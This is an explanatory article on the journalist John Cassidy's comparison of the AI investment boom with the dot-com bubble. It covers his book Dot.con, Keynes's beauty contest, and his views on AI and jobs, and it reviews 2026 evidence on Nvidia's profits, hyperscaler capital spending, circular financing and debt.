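# John Cassidy on whether the AI investment boom is a bubble

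## Who is John Cassidy, and what did he take from the dot-com bubble?

John Cassidy is a British-American journalist who has written about economics for *The New Yorker* since 1995. In the late 1990s he reported on the dot-com bubble, a rise in internet and technology shares that ended in the crash of 2000 to 2002, and he then wrote a history of it, *Dot.con* (2002). He has compared that bubble with the present boom in artificial intelligence, in which investors have bid up technology shares while the companies spend heavily on data centers and chips.

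Cassidy grew up in an Irish immigrant family in a working-class part of Leeds, in northern England. He told the interview podcast Keen On America that the October 1987 stock market crash was one of his first big stories. Michael Klein, who interviews him in *Capitalism Through the Centuries* (Cassidy, 2026), says in his introduction that Cassidy was business editor of *The Sunday Times* in London and deputy editor of the *New York Post* before joining *The New Yorker*, and that he has degrees from Oxford, Columbia and New York University.

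His second book, *How Markets Fail* (2009), was about the 2008 financial crisis and was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. His third, *Capitalism and Its Critics* (2025), is a history of the past 250 years of capitalism told through people who objected to it, from the Luddites (English textile workers who smashed the machines that were taking their jobs) to the French economist Thomas Piketty. In an earlier conversation with Klein, Cassidy traced the idea to the 2016 election campaign, when Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump were attacking American capitalism from opposite sides (*Capitalism and Its Critics*, Cassidy 2025). He told James Surowiecki that he first planned a short book about recent decades, but he kept following the arguments about inequality and exploitation further back, until he reached 1770 (*John Cassidy*, 2025).

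### What a bubble is

A speculative bubble is a rise in asset prices well beyond what the likely future profits can justify, sustained by the expectation of selling at a higher price. Investors can overpay for a company because they have misjudged its prospects, but in a bubble many of them hardly care about its prospects because they plan to sell to somebody else. Wall Street calls this the "greater fool" theory, and Salon's *California scheming* (2002), a favorable review of *Dot.con*, lists it among the forces that Cassidy thought had driven the dot-com mania.

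Investors can't observe future profits, so they use rough gauges. The most common is the price-to-earnings ratio, a company's share price divided by its yearly profit per share. If two companies' shares both cost $100, and one earns $1 a share while the other earns $4, the first trades at 100 times earnings and the second at 25 times. The first company's profit would have to quadruple to bring its ratio down to 25 at the same share price. That would take about ten years at 15 percent annual growth, or about four years at 40 percent.

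That growth only gets the buyer back to $100. For the share price to rise by 10 percent a year, it must reach $259 after ten years. At 25 times earnings, that requires a profit of more than $10 a share, ten times what the company started with. If profit only doubles, to $2, and investors by then pay only 25 times earnings, the share is worth $50, and the buyer has lost half the money even though the company has done well.

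A ratio of 100 therefore doesn't prove there is a bubble, since a few companies do grow that fast. The higher the ratio, the more has to go right for a company to justify its share price. The ratio is meaningless for companies without profits, which included many internet companies in the late 1990s.

### The boom and the crash

The dot-com bubble is usually dated from August 9, 1995, when Netscape, which made an early web browser, held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The company was less than eighteen months old. Its shares sold at $28 and closed that day at $58.25, which made it worth just over $2 billion, as Cassidy recalls in an essay on *Dot.con*. He started at *The New Yorker* a few weeks later.

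Other companies copied Netscape, and the public had more money to give them than in any earlier boom. About a quarter of American households owned shares in 1983. By 1998 almost half did, often through mutual funds, which pool the savings of many small investors. Cassidy stressed this change. Americans moved $170 billion into stock funds in 1996 and 1997 alone, according to figures Salon takes from his book. The funds bought shares, prices rose, and the rise attracted more savers.

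Some of the resulting prices were absurd. When the network equipment maker 3Com spun off Palm, which made handheld computers, investors soon valued Palm far above 3Com, although 3Com still held 95 percent of Palm's shares. In *net loss*, a review in Washington Monthly, the journalist Nicholas Thompson calls this perhaps the best example of the lunacy. Even the most optimistic forecast of future profits cannot explain it, because anyone who bought 3Com was also getting most of Palm.

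The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates early in 2000. Investors' borrowing to buy shares had reached a sixty-year high, and founders were selling stock in their own companies. The Nasdaq composite, an index heavy with technology companies, peaked at a close of 5,048 on March 10, 2000. By the close on October 9, 2002, it had fallen 78 percent to 1,114, and it did not pass its old peak until 2015.

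### The argument of *Dot.con*

Cassidy meant the title as a serious pun. He wrote that deception was central to the bubble and that some of it was intentional, with entrepreneurs, venture capitalists, bankers, analysts and journalists misleading the public about what internet start-ups could earn. But much of it, he wrote, was self-deception by people who wanted quick money and followed the crowd. His main message was that individuals who each behave rationally can together produce "collective insanity."

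The analysts were his clearest case. Mary Meeker of the investment bank Morgan Stanley became a celebrity by championing internet stocks, while her bank wanted the fees from managing those companies' IPOs. This gave analysts like her a reason to be optimistic. Cassidy didn't think it usually made them crooks. In a line Salon quotes, he wrote that the corruption of success on Wall Street "affects people's judgment rather than their probity."

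Cassidy was harder on journalists and government officials. He argued that Wall Street will always inflate a bubble until it bursts, so journalists and officials have to keep the public sane, and both had failed. Editors wanted a person to build the internet story around, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave them his tale of starting the company in a garage. Few reporters mentioned that he had rented a house with a garage so that he could tell the tale later. Among officials, Cassidy's main target was Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, whom he faulted for not deflating the market earlier. Greenspan had come to believe that new technology had changed the economy's rules. According to *DOT.CON*, an unsigned trade review in Publishers Weekly, two chapters of Cassidy's book criticize him.

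Cassidy also blames ordinary investors. According to the publisher's summary of the first edition, Cassidy (2002) concludes that no single person was responsible for a mania that took in tens of millions of Americans. It is less clear how foolish he thought they were. The book has passages about the public's greed and gullibility, but according to the British edition's description of *Dot.Con*, nothing irrational happened and everyone involved, from fund managers to pundits, acted out of self-interest. Reviewers noticed that Cassidy seems to have wanted both explanations.

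### What reviewers disputed

Thompson took the book to be describing a malicious cabal, and he could quote Cassidy's phrase "unscrupulous alliance" in support. He objected that there was no secret to expose, because everybody knew that Meeker and her colleagues had conflicts of interest, and many investors knew a collapse might come and hoped to sell first. In *Dot.Con*, a hostile review published on the technology site Slashdot in February 2002, Mark Welch made the opposite complaint, that Cassidy would not settle on a culprit and half blamed and half acquitted Greenspan, the analysts and the press in turn. Both critics found careless errors. For example, Cassidy wrote that the Altair, a 1975 computer, was named after a character in *Star Wars*, which came out two years later.

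*Dot.Con*, a review by the science writer Charles C. Mann in The American Prospect, used Cassidy's own data to question whether the boom had been a disaster. Of 244 internet companies in the appendix to Cassidy's book that had gone public at least two years before the end of August 2001, 77 no longer existed as independent companies, a failure rate of about one in three. Cassidy had compared the episode with the South Sea bubble of 1720, when by his account only four of 194 new companies survived. Mann also pointed out that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, rose from about 3,800 in January 1995 to a little under 10,000 in January 2002. Cassidy had quoted with approval a Morgan Stanley strategist, Barton Biggs, who warned in 1996 that the market was nearing the conditions of 1929. Mann wrote that investors who ignored Biggs and held an index fund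 had roughly doubled their money.

These tests are weaker than they look. A company can survive while its shareholders lose nearly everything, and Mann granted that many of the survivors were barely alive. The Dow was made up mostly of older businesses. The Nasdaq stood at about 1,290 at the end of 1996, so somebody who ignored Biggs and bought that index then was down about 14 percent in October 2002. But the investment had almost quadrupled by March 2000, so following Biggs's warning was very expensive for three years, even though the index later fell below its 1996 level.

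Cassidy has since moved toward Mann's view of the economic damage. According to the publisher's 2002 summary, the whole country was paying a heavy price. In 2025 Cassidy told Keen On America that the bust had little long-term effect on the economy, and that people had mostly lost "fake money" they thought they had made. He added that Amazon and Google turned out to be real, profitable companies and made fortunes for early investors.

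Thompson also complained that Cassidy had badly underrated the internet, which he had compared unfavorably with indoor plumbing. Thompson has the stronger argument here. Cassidy's skepticism had an economic argument behind it, the only one in the book that Welch had not met elsewhere. If the internet makes it cheap for anyone to open a shop and easy for customers to compare prices, competition should push prices down toward cost, and even a company that is first to attract a huge audience may earn very little. This explained well why most dot-coms failed, but it was a poor guide to the few that succeeded. Cassidy himself now says that the online economy is "innately monopolistic," because serving one more customer costs next to nothing. He told Berny Belvedere, in *How the Right and the Left Converged Against Capitalism*, that he never heard anyone in the 1990s predict this.

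### Keynes's beauty contest

The part of Cassidy's thinking that has lasted best comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes. In a chapter on how investors form expectations in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes likened professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice of all the entrants. The best strategy is to pick the faces you expect other people to pick, rather than the ones you like best. Since the other entrants are reasoning in the same way, you end up guessing what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

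Keynes argued that it is not sensible to pay 25 for an investment you believe to be worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks a share is worth 30 may sensibly pay 40 for it, given good reason to expect a price of 50 by the spring, so a bubble can grow without anyone being a fool. Keynes compared this to musical chairs, which people play with enthusiasm although they all know that some will be left standing when the music stops. His argument answers much of Thompson's objection that everybody knew about the conflicts of interest and many expected a crash. Those facts undermine the word "con" in Cassidy's title, but they are consistent with the theory, which allows a bubble to keep growing while the participants know it is one.

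Some patient investors do step in and sell, Keynes argued, but they need a lot of money, they cannot safely use borrowed money, and the committees that employ them lose patience. A money manager risks more damage to their reputation by being wrong alone for a year or two than by failing along with everyone else. The dot-com years bear this out, since the collapse took so long to arrive that many of the pessimists had already lost their jobs, according to The American Prospect.

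Keynes also explained how a mania in share prices spreads to the rest of the economy. A business has no reason to build something new if it can buy a similar existing company for less. When share prices are very high, it pays to spend extravagantly on a new project if the business can sell it on the stock market at a profit. Keynes called guessing the psychology of the market "speculation" and forecasting what an asset will earn over its whole life "enterprise." He thought speculation did little harm until it began to determine what got built.

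Cassidy applied these ideas to the 2008 crisis in a Carnegie Council talk, *How Markets Fail* (2009). He found some truth in the popular explanations of greed, mass delusion and government meddling, but preferred his own, "rational irrationality." His example was Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, whose board told him in 2005 that the bank was falling behind its rivals and should take more risk. The wise reply was that lending to people who could not repay would end badly. But Prince held short-term stock options and his board judged him by the quarter or the year, so Cassidy thought he would probably have lost his job for saying so. In July 2007, when the mortgage market was already in trouble, Prince told the *Financial Times* that as long as the music was playing, you had to get up and dance.

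Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian free-market economist, described prices as signals that guide what people produce. Cassidy accepts this for most goods, but he argues that in a speculative bubble the signals are wrong, and people who respond sensibly to them do damage.

He still uses the beauty contest, and in the conversation with Belvedere he called such ideas "very useful" but said they have to be applied to the particular facts of each case. He said that people who learned from 2008 that trouble starts in the credit markets now look for the next crisis in private credit, which is loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. They may be right, but they may also be so focused on private credit that they miss a run on stablecoins, the digital tokens that are supposed to hold a fixed value.

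## What has Cassidy said about the AI boom?

Cassidy's *New Yorker* columns on the boom include "Is the A.I. Boom Turning Into an A.I. Bubble?" and "The A.I. Boom and the Spectre of 1929," both from 2025, and "Lessons from the Original Tech Bubble," from June 2026. This account is based on his interviews, not the text of those columns.

Cassidy gave his most direct answer in mid-May 2025, the week *Capitalism and Its Critics* came out, when Andrew Keen, the host of Keen On America, asked him whether AI was just the next chapter of the dot-com boom. He answered separately about finance and technology.

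### Another mania

Cassidy told Keen On America that the two booms are very similar financially. Wall Street was hyping the companies, the press was celebrating AI as the great wave of the future, and investors were so afraid of missing out that they bought shares blindly. He said that, on a skeptical, market-based view, this was "another mania which will eventually burst."

He was firm about the resemblance but less so about the crash. He presented the crash as what you would expect if you looked only at the market, then immediately gave a reason to look further. He also gave no date and no estimate of how far prices might fall. A forecast that a boom will end "eventually" is hard to disprove and of little use to an investor, as Barton Biggs's early warning in 1996 had shown.

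The resemblances Cassidy listed all concern how people behave. They fit Keynes's beauty contest, since someone who buys for fear of missing out is betting on what other buyers will do. But hype and admiring coverage also surrounded Amazon in the late 1990s, and its early shareholders made fortunes. Showing that there is a bubble also requires comparing share prices with likely profits, and he gave Keen no figures for either.

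Hype may be as much a result of rising prices as a cause. The media scholar David Karpf, in *What Should We Have Learned from the Collapse of the New Economy*, describes how the tone of the dot-com boom changed. Early enthusiasts hailed the web as the most transformative invention since the printing press, while later ones mostly said that everybody was going to get rich. Karpf attributes the change mainly to the passage of time. People who have been rich on paper for three weeks can easily believe that the money will vanish, but after three years they are used to it and have elaborate explanations of why it makes sense. If he is right, the amount of hype is a better guide to how long prices have been rising than to when they will stop.

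Cassidy added that for a few weeks after President Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, the AI mania seemed to have burst, but that the market now seemed to be recovering. The market's fall was weak evidence about AI, because the tariffs threatened the profits of almost any company that trades abroad. His remark shows how hard it is to recognize the end of a bubble as it happens, even for someone who has written a history of one.

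### A larger shock than Chinese imports

Cassidy also said that AI might be something new. He said he was not a technical expert and relied on people who knew the systems well and economists who had studied them. The closer you get to the technology, he said, the more alarming it seems.

Cassidy compared the danger to the "China shock," the damage that Chinese imports did to American manufacturing in the 2000s. Textile production basically disappeared, he later told Belvedere, and the losses hit towns that were already struggling. He traces much of Trump's rise to the China shock. He told Keen that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk seemed to think AI would be a much larger shock and would more or less get rid of the professions.

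Altman and Musk are questionable sources for this claim. A month later, Cassidy himself told Lynn Parramore of the Institute for New Economic Thinking that AI companies have a vested interest in saying the technology will change everything. He also said in *What's Next for Capitalism* (Parramore, 2025) that even skeptical economists accept that a new industrial revolution is under way.

The economists are better evidence, because most of them have nothing to sell. Cassidy named Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both of MIT. He said that five or six years earlier they had been fairly optimistic that AI could turn out like the steam engine or the microchip, making workers more productive and raising their wages. They had since become more pessimistic, because companies were racing to release systems that replace workers instead of helping them. A lawyer who drafts contracts faster with AI can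 take on more clients and earn more, but earns nothing if clients can get the same contracts directly from the AI. Cassidy said that if current trends persisted, the result would be a bigger China shock, and that if the economists were right, a huge political backlash was inevitable.

On WNYC's *300 Years of Critiquing Capitalism*, broadcast on May 12, 2025, Cassidy accepted the common argument that new technology creates more jobs than it destroys over the very long term, but said this was no help to the people caught in between. The Luddites' generation waited a long time to benefit. Cassidy told Michael Klein in December 2025 that wages did not keep up with productivity in the first fifty years of Britain's Industrial Revolution, a gap that economic historians call "Engels' Pause."

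Parramore raised a sharper objection from the economist William Lazonick and others, who warn against treating mass job losses as inevitable, partly because employers have used that threat to discipline workers. Cassidy agreed, citing the standard examples of factories replacing the work of artisans and services later replacing much of the work in factories. But services now make up about 80 percent of the American economy, he said, and they seem to be AI's main target. Displaced workers in the earlier cases had a growing sector to move into, and nobody can yet name the next one. One may still emerge, since a handloom weaver in 1810 could hardly have predicted the jobs of 1910.

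### Short cycles and long waves

Cassidy holds both views by distinguishing short economic cycles of boom and bust, driven by finance and debt, from long waves driven by technology, which last for decades. He takes the idea of long waves from Nikolai Kondratiev, an early twentieth-century Russian economist he writes about in *Capitalism and Its Critics*.

The dot-com boom belonged to both kinds of cycle. Cassidy told Keen that the spread of the microchip and the internet through the 1980s and 1990s was a long wave that culminated in the boom of the late 1990s. Share prices then collapsed, but internet use kept growing. AI could follow the same course. If investors pay $100 for a share in an AI company whose eventual profits justify only $40, they will lose 60 percent of their money, but AI may still change how every office works.

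A technology can be worth a great deal to its users even if the people who financed it overpaid. A crash would therefore not show that AI was a fad, and investors cannot infer from AI's usefulness that its shares are a good buy. This is the strongest part of Cassidy's position, and it does not depend on Kondratiev's ideas.

Kondratiev's theory gives him less support. If a long wave lasts about fifty years, there have been only about five since 1770, too few to establish a regular pattern. Cassidy also applies the theory loosely. He told Parramore that AI was a second phase of an "Age of the Microchip" that began in the 1980s, and shortly afterward that it "feels like we're entering a new Kondratiev wave." He said that whether AI would be the third, fourth or fifth industrial revolution depends on how you count.

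Cassidy said the breakthrough came from brute computing power and huge amounts of data rather than from the neural networks behind the new models, which were not particularly new. He thought the combination might be comparable to steam power or electrification. If computing power is what matters, AI companies have a reason to spend heavily on chips and data centers, but that doesn't mean they will earn the money back.

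His fears about jobs also weaken the case for his view that investors are overpaying. Cassidy told Belvedere that if AI replaces workers on a vast scale, the money that used to pay their wages would go to the owners of the technology. In that case, the owners' shares might deserve a very high price.

Cassidy has given two reasons why the owners might not keep the money. One is that machines don't buy goods. He told Belvedere that the economist John Hobson and others worried in the late nineteenth century about who would buy the goods if workers could not afford them. Somebody, he said, will still have to fill the Delta seats to the Caribbean in the winter. The other reason is politics. Cassidy told Klein in April 2026 that a democracy would not accept labor's share of national income sinking toward 40 or even 30 percent. Governments might tax the owners to pay everybody a basic income, or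 buy stakes in the companies through a public fund, as Norway did with its oil money. He raised both as questions about society, but they also give shareholders in AI companies reason to worry. Competition between AI companies could also pass the gains on to their customers, as Cassidy once expected of the internet.

### Weak points on Wall Street

By April 2026 Cassidy was also talking about the credit markets. When Klein asked him what might happen over the next five to ten years, he said another financial crisis was possible, though "maybe not a meltdown." He said cracks were already showing in private credit, and that some of what he saw there reminded him of the years before 2008.

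Lenders were making heavy use of off-balance-sheet vehicles, separate entities that borrow money so that the debt does not appear in the main company's accounts. This makes it hard for outsiders to work out how much the company owes. He also said there was a lot of "marking to model," meaning that a lender values a loan by its own calculation instead of by what a buyer would pay. Suppose a fund has lent $100 million to a company that is now struggling. If nobody trades the loan, the fund may go on reporting it at $98 million until the borrower misses a payment, and then have to admit a large loss all at once. Investors who suspect this may try to withdraw their money first.

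Stablecoins worried him for a different reason. Issuers of the regulated coins hold US government bonds so they can repay anyone who cashes out. He described to Belvedere how trouble in the unregulated coins might spread to the regulated ones. Their issuers would then have to sell bonds quickly to meet withdrawals, which could disturb the bond market that the rest of the financial system depends on. Cassidy raised this as a question and answered, "We just don't know."

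Cassidy named all of these as general risks on Wall Street. In his answer to Klein, he did not say that AI companies had caused them or were especially exposed to them. He mentioned AI later in the same answer, as a possible shock to jobs. Quoting these remarks as his evidence that AI is a bubble would be a mistake.

Cassidy warned Belvedere against expecting the next crisis to start where the last one did, and added that studying past critics of capitalism does not let anyone predict the future. The same caution applies to his own comparison, since an investor who learned from 2000 that bubbles form in the shares of unprofitable companies might miss one in the shares of very profitable companies.

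He also doubts that a crash would change much. He told Klein that the 2008 rescue was in a way "too successful," because the worst of the crisis lasted only about six months and the stock market soon recovered. By early 2010, he said, Congress did not want a major restructuring of the banks.

### What he leaves open

Cassidy sounded less alarmed about jobs in the spring of 2026 than he had a year earlier. He told Klein he was skeptical that AI would lead to "massive, massive job displacement," but said it would certainly lead to significant displacement. He called himself "sort of agnostic" about the larger shock because he is not a technologist. He had told Parramore that we would know in ten or twenty years whether new jobs would replace the old ones.

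In its publicity for *AI & the Crisis of Capitalism*, a talk Cassidy recorded on April 10, 2026, Alternative Radio says that unregulated AI "will likely trigger a global economic crisis" through mass layoffs. That is the radio program's wording, and it is much more confident than what Cassidy told Klein in the conversation that EconoFact published nine days later.

He has been more willing to predict the politics, though these predictions are also usually conditional. In December 2025 he told Klein that if the direst forecasts proved correct, many middle-class professionals might turn into Luddites. He added that, unlike the original Luddites, they can vote, and that he could easily imagine a presidential candidate taking up their cause in 2028. The following month he joined Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Bernie Sanders, for Laura Flanders & Friends' *The Data Center Revolt* (2026), a program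 about local protests against AI data centers. Flanders said that the United States had about 5,400 data centers and could have almost 50 percent more by 2030.

By April, Cassidy saw the beginnings of a left-right alliance against AI. He pointed to Sanders, who wanted a moratorium on new data centers, and to Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and strong critic of big technology companies. Cassidy told Klein that if the labor shock turns out to be real, it will dominate politics for the next ten or fifteen years.

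## How far do profits, spending and debt resemble the late 1990s?

Cassidy's interviews compare investors' behavior in the two booms more than they compare companies' accounts. The evidence on profits, spending and debt comes from other sources, mainly the companies, economists, financial journalists and the Bank of England.

### Profits then and now

The best reason to doubt the comparison with the late 1990s is that the leading companies of the AI boom make enormous profits, while many internet start-ups of that period never made any. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Its net profit was $65.3 billion, or 56 percent of revenue.

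Nvidia's market value was $3.7 trillion on November 18, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That is about 14 times earnings if the company makes the same profit every quarter. A buyer at that price needs the profit to last but not to grow much.

Whether it lasts depends on Nvidia's customers. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, accounted for more than half of its data center sales, $60.1 billion out of $107.6 billion. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, gives that breakdown. If the hyperscalers halved their orders, Nvidia would lose about a quarter of its revenue. It would still owe its suppliers under its purchase commitments, which it has raised from $279 billion to $390 billion.

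A Bank of England official raised the profits objection in December 2025, saying that AI companies, unlike the dot-coms, have positive cash flows and "are not created on hope," according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. But he also mentioned a debate about whether Google was moving into Nvidia's business, and said that not everybody would win. High profits attract competitors, and Nvidia's profits could fall a long way, since it keeps about three quarters of its revenue after the cost of making its products.

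Nvidia's closest counterparts in the 1990s were equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel, not failed dot-coms. The equipment makers' sales boomed while their customers were building networks. The present boom also includes companies without profits. Thompson (2025), in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*, gives the example of Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion before it had a product.

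The hyperscalers had profitable businesses before AI, so they can survive losses that would bankrupt a start-up. But some of their recent profit comes from the boom itself. In *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*, Goldman (2026) cites an article by another *Fortune* journalist, Eva Roytburg, who attributed half of Google's and Amazon's "blowout AI profits" that spring to a stake in Anthropic, the developer of Claude. When new investors pay more for a start-up's shares, existing shareholders can record the rise in the value of their own stakes as profit without receiving any cash. A bubble in AI start-ups could therefore raise the hyperscalers' earnings and make their price-to-earnings ratios look lower. The effect on Nvidia is small so far. Its shareholdings produced net gains of $1.8 billion in the latest quarter, according to Osmonbekov.

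Nvidia's figures also come with a caveat, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission is examining its accounting. One person briefed on the investigation said it was at an early stage and might not lead to charges (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*).

### The growth of capital spending

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent just over $200 billion on such assets in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. In April 2026, Goldman reported that their total for the year could pass $700 billion. By the end of September, the four had already spent over $515 billion. Their own full-year forecasts now total between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

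Forecasts of spending in 2027 vary partly because analysts count different companies. Goldman Sachs strategists expect the five largest American hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion, slightly above the Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *AI Giants' Spending Set to Exceed $1.2 Trillion in 2027* (2026, in Arabic). The research firm TrendForce counts nine American and Chinese companies and expects them to spend more than $1.5 trillion, up 60 percent from 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce had earlier expected growth of 50 percent.

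Technology investment is nearly 5 percent of American GDP, already a larger share than at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to a mid-2026 post on econjared, the economist Jared Bernstein's newsletter. Size alone doesn't make the spending wasteful, since a more valuable technology would justify more investment.

In figures that Thompson quotes from October 2025, the investor and writer Azeem Azhar estimated that companies would spend about $400 billion on AI data centers that year, while AI would bring in about $60 billion in revenue. Spending would then be between six and seven times revenue. He put the ratio at about four to one for telecom companies during the fiber-optic boom of the 1990s and about two to one for American railroads in the 1870s.

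A ratio for a single year makes a growing business look worse than it is. A data center that opens in 2026 earned nothing in 2025, when the company was paying for it. But railroads also had to lay track before they could sell tickets, so this delay doesn't explain why the AI figure is so much higher. If Azhar's estimates are roughly right, AI revenue has to grow much more than railroad revenue did to catch up with the spending.

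### How long the equipment lasts

Depreciation is the yearly charge against profit that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. If the hyperscalers buy $700 billion of equipment and write it off evenly over five years, the charge is $140 billion a year. In the first year, they pay $700 billion, but only $140 billion comes off their reported profits. If they spend the same amount every year, the charge rises to $280 billion in the second year and reaches $700 billion in the fifth.

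The real charge would be lower, because part of the money goes on buildings and power connections, which last much longer than five years. For the chips, a five-year charge may be too low, because most analysts think companies will have to replace their most advanced chips every two or three years, according to Thompson. Over three years, the charge on $700 billion of chips would be $233 billion a year. But replacing a chip doesn't always mean scrapping it, because a company can keep using older chips for easier work.

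Depreciation also makes an investment boom look more profitable than it is while it lasts. Suppose Nvidia sells a hyperscaler $100 of chips that cost $25 to make. Nvidia reports a gross profit of $75 at once, while the hyperscaler spreads its $100 cost over five years and reports only $20 in the first. Even if the chips never earn any revenue, the sale adds $55 to the two companies' combined profit that year. It then subtracts $20 in each of the next four years, leaving a total loss of $25, the cost of making the chips. Large profits during the building phase are therefore weak evidence that the investment will pay off.

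Fiber-optic cable and railroad track last much longer than AI chips. Telecom companies in the 1990s laid far more fiber than anyone needed, and many of the investors lost their money, but internet companies used the cable once demand had grown. An idle AI chip loses much of its value within a few years, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. If demand for AI arrives five years late, the buildings and power lines will still be useful, but the owners will have to replace most of the chips.

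On the other hand, much of the fiber in the 1990s lay unused from the start, while AI companies today are "hungry, if not starving" for more computing power, according to Goldman. A chip that is in use from its first day can earn back its price before it becomes obsolete, if customers pay enough for the work.

### Circular financing

Some demand for Nvidia's chips depends on money from Nvidia. In 2025 it committed $100 billion to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and OpenAI was to buy Nvidia's chips. In *Is AI a Boom or a Bubble?*, Carvão (2025) compared the market with the dot-com bubble and warned that such circular financing can distort expectations.

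Suppose Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares, and OpenAI spends the money on chips that cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, but its cash has fallen by $2.5 billion. In effect, it has swapped chips for a stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI succeeds, the stake may be worth $10 billion or more, and the profit was real. If OpenAI fails, Nvidia has to write off the stake and has lost the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips. In the meantime, investors have seen $10 billion of sales and may bid up the shares of both companies, which would make it easier to repeat the deal.

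Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School told Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*, that outsiders find it hard to tell how many chips Nvidia would sell without its own support. But Nvidia's purchases of other companies' shares would explain only a minority of its sales, even if every dollar had come back as a chip order. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on these shares in the nine months to October 25, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov. Its revenue in the last six of those months alone was $212 billion.

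Guarantees can support many more sales than that, because Nvidia pays nothing unless a borrower fails to repay. Its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, but it had paid nothing under them by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of that amount supports a data center campus for OpenAI in Ohio. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, has said the guarantee applies only once the project's financing, land, power and equipment orders are under way.

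According to Estrada, Kress questioned internally last spring how Nvidia chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. On November 17 she told analysts that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support.

Lucent and Nortel did something similar in the 1990s. They lent billions to new network operators, which used the loans to buy the lenders' equipment before they had enough paying customers. The equipment makers booked the sales as revenue. When the operators defaulted, most of that revenue turned out to have been the lenders' own money. Nvidia has much larger profits to absorb such losses, and some of its customers are among the richest companies in the world. But James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed," because a slowdown in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes in AI companies.

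### Borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

The hyperscalers paid for most of the early spending with profits from their older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, but that money is running short. According to econjared, analysts in mid-2026 expected the combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to fall to around $4 billion in the third quarter. The quarterly average since the pandemic was $45 billion. The "positive cash flows" that the Bank of England official cited in December 2025 are therefore a weaker defense than they were.

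Companies are borrowing to fill the gap. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That equals about two fifths of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend this year. Including chipmakers and data center operators, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects the industry's financing needs to grow again in 2027 and expects it to borrow more through private credit.

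Besides issuing bonds, hyperscalers pay for data centers through off-balance-sheet vehicles. Cassidy worried in April 2026 that such vehicles were a weakness across Wall Street generally. The hyperscaler typically promises to rent the building for many years, even if it no longer needs the space. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

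The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank does not predict a crash, and it says that AI investment has supported global growth, that the British financial system has been resilient, and that recent market swings have had limited effects elsewhere.

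Debt matters because it affects who suffers if the boom ends. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but a default can leave lenders unable to pay their own debts, spreading losses to people who never bought an AI share. Even if Cassidy is right that the dot-com bust did little lasting damage, an AI bust could be worse if lenders have financed more of the investment.

### The case for the spending

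People who defend the spending can point to strong demand. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported in late October that both companies' cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, were growing strongly. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) described demand as "hot" and the spending as "monstrous." Microsoft did cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to suppliers delivering capacity late. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter and growth of about 75 percent in its next fiscal year, according to *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (EconoTimes, 2026).

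The technology is also improving quickly. The Bank of England says the most advanced AI systems have become more capable since July, notably as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A company that can hand whole tasks to an AI system may pay far more for it than for a chatbot.

But most of these figures measure what AI companies and their suppliers buy from one another. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and books revenue when OpenAI rents its computers, and Amazon has a similar relationship with Anthropic. The money ultimately has to come from the households and businesses that use AI, so the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a better test than the revenue of Nvidia. In 2025, when OpenAI promised to pay the cloud company Oracle $60 billion a year, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan pointed out that OpenAI didn't yet earn that much. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in mid-2026, but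 both had filed to sell shares to the public, and econjared expected the share sales to give investors a clearer view of their profits and losses.

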